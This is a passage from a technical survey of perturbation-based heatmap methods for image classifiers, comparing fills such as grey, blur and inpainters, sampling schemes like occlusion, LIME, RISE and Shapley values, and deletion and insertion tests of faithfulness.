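| Method and fill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
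|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.7% | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| Occlusion, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Occlusion, inpainter | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, inpainter | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Meaningful perturbation, blur | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| MP2, blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| MP2, inpainter | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 |
| FIDO, inpainter | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.199 |

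The inpainter lowered the localisation error slightly each time. For MP2 the difference is about seven images out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. Simplifying the search had a far larger effect, with MP2's error five percentage points lower than meaningful perturbation's when both used the same blur. Occlusion located objects poorly with either fill. The paper gives the error for the baseline, a box around the whole photograph, as 39.7 per cent in one place and 38.56 in another. If the lower figure is right, the baseline has a lower error than occlusion even with the inpainter.

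Agarwal and Nguyen report an error for FIDO that is about half of what Chang and colleagues reported. The two figures are not comparable, because Agarwal and Nguyen used only correctly classified images and tuned the cut-off for the highlighted area.

The deletion scores are better evidence for the inpainter. It improved them for all three methods on both collections, and it helped MP2 more than the simplified search had. The test replaces pixels with grey, which should, if anything, favour maps made with grey. LIME with the inpainter has the lowest, and therefore best, score on both collections, although Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2 with the inpainter did best.

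### Stability

Agarwal and Nguyen expected realistic fills to make heatmaps less sensitive to arbitrary settings. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they changed one setting of each method and compared the resulting maps using structural similarity, where a score of 1 means the maps are identical, and rank correlation, where 1 means they rank the pixels in the same order.

| What they changed | Structural similarity, usual fill → inpainter | Rank correlation, usual fill → inpainter |
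|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: five patch sizes | 0.698 → 0.781 | 0.404 → 0.317 |
| LIME: five random sets of deletions | 0.553 → 0.647 | 0.573 → 0.667 |
| MP2: three mask sizes | 0.476 → 0.479 | 0.522 → 0.698 |

LIME became more stable on both measures. MP2's structural similarity barely improved, and occlusion's rank correlation fell, although the paper describes the two versions as "on par" there.

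LIME probably gained because greying out many segments at once causes strong missingness bias. The classifier assigned about a fifth of a sample of 100,000 greyed LIME images to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. When LIME greyed out the background in one image of a freight car, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. If nearly every deletion brings the probability close to zero, the differences between segments are mostly noise, and a new random set of deletions gives a different map.

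Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, found the opposite for LIME. They made ten maps for each of 100 photographs and measured how well the rankings of the top ten segments agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.889 without an inpainter, 0.723 with DeepFill and 0.852 with LaMa, a newer inpainter. Their version of LIME fills each segment with its own average colour, which disturbs the picture less than grey, and they used twice as many deletions per map as Agarwal and Nguyen's stability test. An inpainter may therefore stabilise LIME only when the alternative fill is poor and there are few deletions per map. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting itself adds variation, because the content generated for a gap depends on the other gaps around it.

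They also measured how far the filled images were from real photographs, using the internal features of the network they were explaining. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for average colours and 56.5 for DeepFill. With many gaps at once, DeepFill, the older inpainter, produced images further from real photographs than patches of flat colour did. Generated content is therefore not always realistic, and Chang and colleagues themselves warn that FIDO can only be as good as its generative model.

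### Grey squares beside the object

Occlusion locates objects poorly partly because a grey square can change an object's probability without touching the object. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a grey square 53 pixels wide across a photograph of a nail, and the probability of "nail" began to fall well before the square reached the nail. Across 1,000 photographs, a grey square outside the labelled box changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square. If the grey square raises the scores of other classes, the probability of the correct class falls. These changes appear on the heatmap as a broad halo around the object.

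But the classifier may also use the background. A grey square hides it, whereas an inpainter replaces it with something very similar. Some of the 0.09 could then be a correct measurement, and the 0.04 would be too low. We can't tell from this experiment, because nobody knew how much the network relied on the backgrounds.

### Replacing snow with snow

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this problem, using the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. An inpainter restores a deleted patch of snow from the snow around it, and replaces a deleted dog with more snow.

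Suppose the classifier gives a husky in snow a 0.90 probability of being a wolf. Replacing a patch of snow with generated snow leaves the probability at 0.90, so the patch scores 0. Replacing the dog with snow might raise the probability to 0.95, which would give the dog a score of −0.05. The heatmap would then leave out the snow, which is the only feature the classifier uses, and show the dog as evidence against "wolf", although the classifier ignores the dog. With a grey fill, the snow could at least show up.

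The feature does not appear on the map because the fill restores it, as with the blue sky behind the airliner. This is a serious fault because finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to make a heatmap.

If all the snow in a photograph were deleted at once, the inpainter would have none to copy, but it would have to invent a background from the animal alone. Agarwal and Nguyen deleted the background from 50 photographs of birds, and DeepFill filled it with feathers and beaks. They attribute FIDO's weaker results to this problem, because the preservation game often requires filling in a background from the object alone. Their comparison does not prove this, since FIDO and MP2 also search for masks in different ways.

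Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should not depend on the image, and they design one for each network instead. Without such a fill, a second map made with the average colour is as useful for checking generated fills as it is for checking blur. If a region outside the object scores high only on the second map, the inpainter may have restored a shortcut there, though a further test has to rule out that the network is reacting to the colour.

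### Leftover edges and running time

An inpainter can also restore the deleted object. Lindl and colleagues deleted a segment containing three rose hips, but the segment did not quite cover them, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from the remaining edges. Widening the gap by a few pixels removed the fruit. On 100 photographs, widening by 3 pixels gave the best (lowest) average on the saliency metric, at −1.82, compared with −1.77 without widening and −1.69 with 8 pixels. LIME with average colours scored −1.63. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs.

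Inpainting makes heatmaps slower to compute. LIME took Lindl and colleagues 4.4 seconds per map with average colours, 8.7 with DeepFill and 12.1 with LaMa. Agarwal and Nguyen report about 0.2 seconds per fill for DeepFill. At that rate, the 4,356 fills for one of their occlusion maps take almost 15 minutes, and the 462,250 fills of prediction difference analysis would take more than a day.

### Healthy tissue as a fill

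In medical images, deletion can be made more specific by replacing diseased tissue with healthy tissue. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020), Major, Lenis and colleagues trained an inpainter only on healthy mammograms so that it would not learn to generate tumours. They then searched for a small, smooth mask that, when filled in by the inpainter, would change the classifier's output to healthy.

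To check the fills, they measured the chance that the classifier would rank a random scan with a mass above a random healthy one. This was 0.89 for the original scans, 0.88 after they filled holes in healthy tissue, and 0.83 after they filled holes in the masses. The small drop for healthy tissue shows that filling alone did little harm. But 0.83 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so either part of the masses survived or the classifier also uses tissue elsewhere.

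The heatmaps from Major and colleagues were closer to the masses marked by radiologists than those from two methods that don't use perturbation, and covered only about 2 per cent of the breast. The inpainting may not be the reason, because without the penalties for size and roughness, the average distance from the masses rose from 137 to 163 pixels, about the same as for one of the two other methods. Major and colleagues did not test blur or noise, which they considered unsuitable for mammograms.

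A "healthy" inpainter solves the snow problem for the lesion, because it should not fill the gap with more tumour. It could still reproduce a shortcut that runs through the whole scan, such as a particular scanner's grain.

In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) tested existing heatmaps by filling suspected tumours on microscope slides with generated tissue. They used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing random noise step by step, and trained it on normal lymph node tissue. As evidence of realism, they report that the filled slides differed less from the originals than slides with any simple fill, at 0.038 against 0.070 for blur on a standard measure of visual difference. But a fill that left the tumour untouched would score a perfect 0. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same measure in their bird test and counted a larger difference as better, because it meant the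 bird was gone.

As Afshar and colleagues deleted the highlighted areas, the tumour probability also stayed higher when they filled the gaps with generated tissue than when they used the average colour. The diffusion model may have left signs of the tumour, or the flat colour may have pushed the classifier towards "normal" for the wrong reason.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) goes further and generates a healthy version of the entire scan. This version serves as the reference image for methods that follow the classifier's gradients from a reference to the real scan. One of the paper's two generators uses the classifier's own feedback to determine what looks healthy, which risks circular reasoning. The other, a diffusion model, works without the classifier.

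### Choosing what to put in the gap

Recent diffusion models also accept a written prompt, so a researcher can choose the new content instead of letting the model continue the background. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use this to test existing heatmaps in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They replace the highest-scored parts of an image with content showing the classifier's second-choice class. If the heatmap is right, the prediction should switch to that class.

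They take precautions because the generator, Stable Diffusion, has limits. It can't draw some closely related ImageNet classes, so they leave those out. It fills in scattered single pixels badly, so they delete blocks of 16 pixels. When more than half the image is missing, it often adds a second object, which changes the prediction whether or not the deleted region mattered.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion to examine a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They took 44 images in which the network had found seals with reasonable confidence. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the network found no seals in 36 of the images. When they asked for boats instead, Stable Diffusion drew no boat in 24 images. The network still reported a seal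 in half of the 20 images with a plausible boat. That could be a weakness of the network, or Stable Diffusion may have drawn boats that look like seals.

They cite a speed for diffusion models of 50,000 images in five days on one processor. At that speed, a fill takes almost 9 seconds and an occlusion map takes more than ten hours. Faster generators would shorten this, but Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend the method for selected checks rather than routine use.

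One of their checks avoids the snow problem by keeping the seals and pasting them onto 15 generated backgrounds, including deserts, offices and city streets. The network missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 new pictures, so it rarely needed the ice and water around them. It failed most often on beaches, where it missed 14 of 44. The same swap would show that the wolf classifier relies on snow, because it would stop labelling a husky as a wolf when the background changed from snow to desert.

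## Which regions should be deleted, and how many at once?

Two heatmaps made with the same fill can still disagree, because the sampling scheme decides which regions disappear together. To compare schemes, suppose the fill $r$ is fixed and the image has $n$ regions, which together form the set $N$. Let $v(S)$ be the class probability when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible and the fill covers the rest:

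$$v(S) = f_c\big(m_S \odot x + (1-m_S)\odot r\big)$$

Each scheme tests some of these sets and combines the results in its own way.

### Two toy classifiers

Suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. The "either" classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 if A or B is visible, and 0.1 otherwise, like the network that needs only one of a car's two wheels. The "both" classifier gives 0.9 only if A and B are both visible, like a network that predicts "horse cart" only when the horse and the cart are both visible. Neither classifier uses C.

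| Sampling scheme | "Either": A, B, C | "Both": A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| LIME, if each further deletion halves an image's weight | 0.27, 0.27, 0 | 0.53, 0.53, 0 |
| RISE, with each region kept half the time | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Smallest deletion mask | Deletes A and B | Deletes only one of them |
| Smallest preservation mask | Keeps only one of them | Keeps A and B |

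Occlusion deletes one region at a time, so the score of region $i$ is

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The map is blank for the "either" classifier, because when one region is deleted, the other always keeps the probability the same. The scores for the "both" classifier add up to 1.6, although deleting the whole image lowers the probability by only 0.8.

### Shapley values

Samek and colleagues describe Shapley values as occlusion with a much broader set of patterns. The Shapley value of a region is the average increase in probability when it becomes visible, over all sets of other regions that might be visible already:

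$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

For region A, the sum has four terms.

| Already visible | Weight | Increase, "either" | Increase, "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The bottom row is occlusion, which compares the image lacking only A with the whole image. Blücher and colleagues point out that prediction difference analysis measures the same single term. That term has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley average, which is 2 per cent with 50 regions.

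Shapley values always add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the whole image and the empty one, here 0.8. Partly for this reason, Covert and colleagues consider them the most complete summary of a model's behaviour. But A's Shapley value is 0.4 for both toy classifiers, so the Shapley values alone, unlike occlusion, cannot show whether A is replaceable or indispensable.

Shapley values also depend more on the fill. They weight every number of visible regions equally, so about half of each score comes from images that are more than half deleted, where missingness bias can be strong.

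### LIME

The segments that LIME deletes at random are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. LIME looks for one number per segment, $b_i$, so that adding up the numbers of the visible segments predicts the classifier's output as closely as possible:

$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_n}\ \sum_S \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i\in S} b_i\Big)^2$$

The weight $\pi(S)$ is larger for images closer to the original. LIME also limits how many segments can have a nonzero score. For the photographs in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the limit was ten.

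The weights largely determine what the scores mean. Covert and colleagues prove that the fit gives exactly the occlusion scores if only the original image and the images with one deletion get any weight. Another choice of weights gives Shapley values. In the toy example, the LIME scores lie between the occlusion scores and the Shapley values, at 0.27 for "either" and 0.53 for "both".

A sum can represent neither toy classifier exactly. If all sets have equal weight, the best fit for the "either" classifier is 0.3, plus 0.4 if A is visible and 0.4 if B is visible. It predicts 0.7 when one is visible and an impossible 1.1 when both are, although the true probability is 0.9 in both cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled images and showing the result to the user, which would reveal the poor fit.

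### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a region by the average class probability over the random masks that leave it visible:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\big[v(S)\mid i\in S\big]$$

Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) makes a mask for an image 224 pixels wide by keeping or deleting each cell of a 7 × 7 grid with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to 256 pixels, with gradual transitions between cells to avoid adding sharp edges to the image, and cuts out a 224-pixel square at a random position. The grid alone allows about 560 trillion patterns, from which RISE draws 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

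Region C scores 0.7 for the "either" classifier, although the classifier ignores it, because at least one of A and B is visible three quarters of the time when C is visible (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7). Only the differences between RISE scores are therefore informative. A scores 0.2 higher than C for each classifier, so these differences, like Shapley values, don't distinguish the two classifiers.

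A relevant region's lead over an irrelevant one depends on how much of the image stays visible. If any one of $k$ regions is enough and each stays visible with probability $p$, the lead is $0.8(1-p)^k$. For a photograph of ten goldfish ($k = 10$), that is 0.0008 when half the image is visible, but 0.28 when a tenth is. This fits the result of Brunke and colleagues, who got consistent maps for a goldfish photograph only with a tenth of the image visible.

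For the "both" classifier, the lead is $0.8p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.2 to 0.07 when the visible share drops from a half to a tenth. No single visible share suits both kinds of evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the distribution of deletions as one of the assumptions that define a score, and recommends that researchers report it.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME and a sliding grey window on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, RISE had the best deletion score, at 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the window. But the methods also differed in their number of runs. RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME 1,000, while a 64-pixel window with a stride of 8 has only 441 positions.

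LIME with a grey fill also had a better deletion score than occlusion in Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, where it used less than a quarter as many runs. The number of runs therefore does not fully explain the difference, and deleting several regions together seems to help on this test.

### Searching for the smallest mask

For whole regions, the deletion game of Fong and Vedaldi looks for the set of deletions $D$ that minimises

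$$\lambda |D| + v(N\setminus D)$$

With the "either" classifier, deleting A and B together lowers the probability by 0.8 and adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. The search therefore marks both when $\lambda$ is below 0.4, whereas occlusion marks neither.

With the "both" classifier, deleting A alone lowers the probability to 0.1. Deleting B as well would only add to the penalty, so the smallest mask covers either the horse or the cart. In practice the penalty counts pixels, so it favours the smaller of the two. The other object looks irrelevant, although hiding it alone would also lower the probability by 0.8.

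A minimal mask can therefore leave out evidence that the classifier needs. This matters for the claim that meaningful perturbation gives more concentrated maps with fewer spurious areas, since a map can also be compact because it omits relevant evidence. In this example, an occlusion map of the same image would show the missing region.

The preservation game minimises $\lambda|S| - v(S)$ over the visible set $S$, which leads to the opposite omission, as with the car's second wheel. Covert and colleagues similarly warn that methods which select a set of features may pick just one from a correlated group.

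One remedy is to search for both properties together. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define two measures for a set of regions:

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(S), \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - v(N\setminus S)$$

For both toy classifiers, the average of the two is 0.9 for A and B together but 0.5 for A alone. A search that maximises this average, minus a penalty below 0.4 per region, therefore marks both regions for both classifiers. The hybrid game of Fong and colleagues uses the same principle.

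The two measures also distinguish the classifiers when considered separately. On its own, A has a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.1 for "either", and a sufficiency of 0.1 and a necessity of 0.9 for "both".

### What a map costs

The number of possible sets of regions doubles with each additional region, so exact Shapley values soon become impractical to compute. Occlusion needs only about one model run per region.

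| Method and settings | Classifier runs for one map |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 29-pixel patch, stride 3 | 4,356 |
| Prediction difference analysis, 10-pixel patch, stride 1, ten fills | 462,250 |
| Meaningful perturbation, 300 steps | 300 forward and 300 backward passes |
| LIME, 50 segments | 1,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 16 regions | 65,536 |
| Exact Shapley values, 50 regions | About 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

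Prediction difference analysis takes about a hundred times as much computation as occlusion, mainly because it moves the patch in small steps and fills each position repeatedly, rather than because it uses conditional sampling. With a stride of 3 and one fill per position, Zintgraf and colleagues' 10-pixel patch would need only 5,184 runs. The map would be noisier, since each pixel's score would use about a hundredth as many fills.

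Meaningful perturbation requires the least computation of the three main methods, but its advantage over LIME is smaller than Fong and Vedaldi's comparison suggests. They compare their 300 steps with 5,000 samples for LIME, whereas the default in Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments was 1,000. Each step includes a forward pass and a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long, so 300 steps take roughly as long as 900 forward passes. The steps must also run one after another, while a computer can process many occlusion, LIME or RISE images at the same time.

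Random sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute. One way is to put the regions in a random order, reveal them one by one, and record how much each raises the probability. Each region's average increase over many orders approximates its Shapley value.

Even this can be slow with many regions. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and uses 50,000 samples, which takes about 50 hours at the reported speed of about an hour per 1,000 samples. Ordinary Shapley values should take less work, because the paper's method estimates a whole matrix of values rather than one per region.

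### Sampling noise

Occlusion with a fixed fill gives the same map every time, but maps from LIME, RISE and sampled Shapley values vary between runs because these methods sample at random. Halving the random error generally takes four times as many samples. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some RISE maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size, and show examples where the background stays highlighted.

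Part of this noise is avoidable. For each pixel, RISE adds up the outputs for all masks that keep it, then divides by the expected number of such masks instead of the actual number. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 whatever the mask hides, so that no region matters. With 8,000 masks, each region should stay visible in 4,000, but the actual number typically varies by about 45, which makes the scores vary by about 0.01.

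That is more than ten times the lead of 0.0008 in the goldfish example. Dividing by the actual number would remove this error without any extra runs.

*GeoXplain* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather models, measured how well RISE maps from independent sets of masks agree. The average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered only nine case variants, but both figures fit the usual formula for averaging independent noise, which gives a correlation of $N/(N+482)$ for $N$ masks. If the formula also holds for larger numbers, 8,000 masks would give 0.94.

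The many unstable maps found by Brunke and colleagues suggest that photographs can be harder, so a RISE map is worth making twice, with different random masks, before interpreting its details.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* suggests stratified sampling to make RISE more efficient. Stratified sampling ensures an even spread of samples, for example by keeping every region equally often.

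### Schemes that need fewer runs

Recent methods use the results so far to choose which sets of regions to test next, or to predict the results for untested sets. *ShapleyOG* (2026) estimates Shapley values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts untested values and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Its experiments include a ResNet-18 with images divided into 14 segments. With 4,096 runs, the errors of the estimators it compares differ by a factor of thousands, so the choice of estimator can matter far more than doubling the number of runs. With only 14 segments, though, testing all 16,384 sets is also feasible.

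Other methods look for the most important regions directly. Greedy search starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that raises the probability most, until the image is complete. The order in which it adds the regions becomes the heatmap. With 64 regions, Gu and colleagues count about 4,080 runs, and doubling the number of regions would roughly quadruple the number of runs.

*PhaseWin* (2026) works through the regions in phases and considers only a limited window of candidates in each step, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions. In tests by Gu and colleagues on photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, it needed about 1,750 runs and had an insertion score of 0.804 (higher is better), compared with 0.841 for greedy search.

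*PhaseWin* also proves that its results stay close to those of greedy search under certain conditions. One is that a region adds less when more of the image is already visible. The "both" classifier violates this condition, because the cart adds nothing to an empty image but 0.8 once the horse is visible.

Greedy search itself has trouble with this classifier. In the first step, A, B and C each give 0.1 on their own, so the search cannot distinguish the horse or the cart from the irrelevant region.

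Gu and colleagues developed TRACE to find such combinations by testing whole sets of regions. It draws random sets of a fixed size $k$, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. With $k=2$, it would find A and B as soon as it drew them together, because that pair scores 0.9 and every other pair scores 0.1.

When greedy search started from the set that TRACE found, the insertion score on the same photographs rose from 0.841 to 0.848 and the number of runs fell to about 3,730. But the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142, and it worsened in all six comparisons across ResNet-101 and a second network.

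This is likely because TRACE scored sets only by sufficiency in these experiments. It can then rank one wheel that is enough for "car" above the two wheels that must both be deleted to change the prediction. Scoring necessity as well would address this, but would take two runs per set instead of one.

TRACE also requires the user to choose $k$ in advance. With $k=1$, every region scores 0.1 for the "both" classifier, so the search can find the horse or the cart only by chance.

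## Can deletion tests show which heatmap is most faithful?

A heatmap ranks the parts of an image by importance. To check the ranking, a researcher can delete the highest-ranked parts and see whether the classifier's output falls. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed a test of this kind because the field had no objective measure of heatmap quality. In the paper's example, a heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible but doesn't show what separates the digit from an 8 or a 9.

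The test, known as pixel flipping, deletes the highest-scored pixels, runs the classifier, deletes the next few, and continues until nothing is left. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two ways to sum up the result. A good heatmap has a low deletion score (the area under the curve of the class probability), because the probability falls early. The insertion score starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the pixels, highest-scored first, so a high score is good. If $T_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scored of $n$ regions, and $v(S)$ is again the class probability when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the scores are

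$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(N\setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(T_k)$$

Both scores depend only on how a heatmap ranks the regions, not on the values it gives them. The table applies them to the two toy classifiers from the last section. The "either" classifier needs A or B, the "both" classifier needs A and B, and neither classifier uses C.

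| Order in the heatmap | "Either": deletion | "Either": insertion | "Both": deletion | "Both": insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The second order wrongly puts C ahead of B. This error doesn't change the insertion score for "either", because A alone restores the output, or the deletion score for "both", because deleting A alone brings the output down. A smallest deletion mask for "both" marks only one of the two regions, and leaving out the other doesn't worsen the deletion score.

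A heatmap can also mark many irrelevant regions without worsening its deletion score, as long as it ranks them below the real evidence, because the order of the remaining regions makes no difference once that evidence is gone. Researchers can detect these regions better with images for which they already know what the classifier uses.

### The test needs a fill too

Pixel flipping must replace the deleted pixels with something, so its result depends on the choice of fill, just as a heatmap does. The fill matters even for a very simple model that multiplies two features by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the results. For the input (1, 4), the output is 7. The table compares a fill of zeros with a fill of dataset means, which are 0 and 2.

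| Fill | Drop from deleting feature 1 | Drop from deleting feature 2 | Deletion score, feature 1 first | Deletion score, feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Dataset means | 3 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.67 |

The best heatmap ranks feature 2 first when the test replaces deleted features with zeros, but feature 1 first when it replaces them with their means. Unusual inputs cannot explain the reversal, since the model applies the same simple formula to every input. The ranking changes because filling with zeros measures how much a feature contributes in total, while filling with the means measures how much it contributes by differing from its usual value.

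*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the general idea of faithfulness does not determine which comparisons matter, so anyone running a test must justify its comparisons by the explanation's purpose.

In any linear model, deleting feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $r_i$ its fill. Each drop carries over to every later step of the test, so deleting the features in order of their drops, largest first, gives the lowest deletion score. Occlusion with the same fill measures exactly these drops, so it gets the best possible score whatever fill the test uses.

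Picard and colleagues prove a version of this result. If the test fills with zeros, occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one) and the gradient multiplied by the input all get the best score on a linear model. All four rank the features by $w_i x_i$. The proof assumes that the first three also use zeros as their fill or reference. In the example above, an occlusion map made with the means would score worse on this test.

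Their second proposition is that gradient maps, which rank features by their weights alone, do best on a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "deleted" feature. As printed, this is backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to feature 1 raises the output from 7 to 8.5 on average, while adding it to feature 2 raises it only to 7.5. Starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest, and therefore best, deletion score, so the gradient map scores worst. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but on both the weights and the input when features are set to zero.

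Blücher and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to measure how much better a map scores when the test uses the same fill as the map. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 25 segments, made Shapley value maps with four fills, and tested each map with all four. The table shows how far each map's score (insertion minus deletion) fell below that of the map whose fill matched the test.

| Fill in the test | Map: average colour | Map: training patches | Map: colour from the image | Map: simple inpainting |
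|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training patches | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colour from the image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching map came first in three of the four tests and narrowly lost the fourth. Its advantage was at most 0.07, too little to decide every comparison. In the test with simple inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours into the gap, even the worst-matched Shapley map scored 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the best map from any other method.

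The same benchmark also compares two sampling schemes with a single fill, simple inpainting. Shapley values scored 0.47 and PredDiff, which deletes one segment at a time, scored 0.33, a gap the fill cannot explain. But pixel flipping deletes many segments together, as Shapley values do, so the gap may reflect a bias in the test towards their sampling scheme as well as a real difference in faithfulness.

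Meaningful perturbation has a similar advantage because it searches for a small deletion that lowers the class probability, which is what the deletion score rewards.

### Changing the fill changes the winner

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used eleven fills, including plain colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion rankings changed so much with the fill that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

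Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, did this deliberately. They used handwritten digits to compare gradient maps, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the pixels by working backwards through the network. Gradient maps had the best deletion score and LRP the worst with a noise fill, but LRP had the best with blur.

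Any of the three methods could win on a set of chest X-rays when the test settings also varied in how many pixels were deleted at each step and how the scores were normalised. On 100 ImageNet photographs, gradient maps won every time, though sometimes by a very small margin. The study proposes averaging each method's rank over all reasonable settings. This makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it gives an unsuitable fill the same weight as a good one.

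In the ResNet-50 experiments, the insertion rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues warn that this may be because the insertion score depends more on out-of-distribution images. At each step, they measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. They then looked at the steps that supply 80 per cent of each score, a cut-off they chose. Most of these steps involved out-of-distribution images for insertion, but most did not for deletion.

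The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, so the heatmap that gets the network out of this unfamiliar state fastest scores highest. That heatmap may not be the one that best identifies the evidence for the original prediction. On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were less stable than on the ResNet-50, and the deletion rankings were still unreliable.

### A fill made for one network

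A good fill for these tests should remove information without moving the image far from the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how much information a fill removed by how far the network's raw scores shrank as the fill covered more of the image. No existing fill did well on both criteria, since those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

An inpainter does not solve the problem, partly because it can restore what the test deletes. In one example, the test deleted scattered pixels based on one heatmap and a more orderly pattern of pixels based on another. The inpainter rebuilt almost the same picture from both, so two very different heatmaps would get similar deletion scores.

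Their alternative is to compute a separate fill for each network. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which sets its position. They keep the strengths $r$ at their average for the dataset and search for the phases $\varphi$ that bring the network's last set of features, $f_\ell$, as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

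Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If the features reach zero, only the constants in the final layer determine the output. The fills for nine networks looked very different from one another, so an image that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

This fill offered a better compromise between the two properties than the existing ones. But some of the improvement follows from how the fill was made, because features near zero automatically give small raw scores and limit the distance to the nearest training image. The search also applies to a whole image of fill, and a piece of that image next to half a dog may still affect the network. Even a better compromise does not show that the resulting ranking of heatmaps is correct.

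### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher and colleagues looked for a test whose result depends less on the fill. They combined five fills, four numbers of segments and two ResNet-50s into 40 ways of deleting parts of an image, which they call occlusion strategies. With each strategy, they ranked five heatmap methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. All five methods used gradients or LRP rather than perturbation. The 40 strategies produced 17 different rankings when the test deleted the most important segments first, and 23 when it deleted the least important first.

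Deleting segments from least to most important produces the same images as the insertion test, in reverse order, so the second set of rankings is the same as one based on insertion scores.

To compare the strategies, they introduced the reference-out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS), which is the average probability of the originally predicted class as the test deletes segments in random order. A high score means that the network can still recognise what remains. Fills from a diffusion model scored highest, while patches from training images scored lowest because they add content that conflicts with the rest of the picture.

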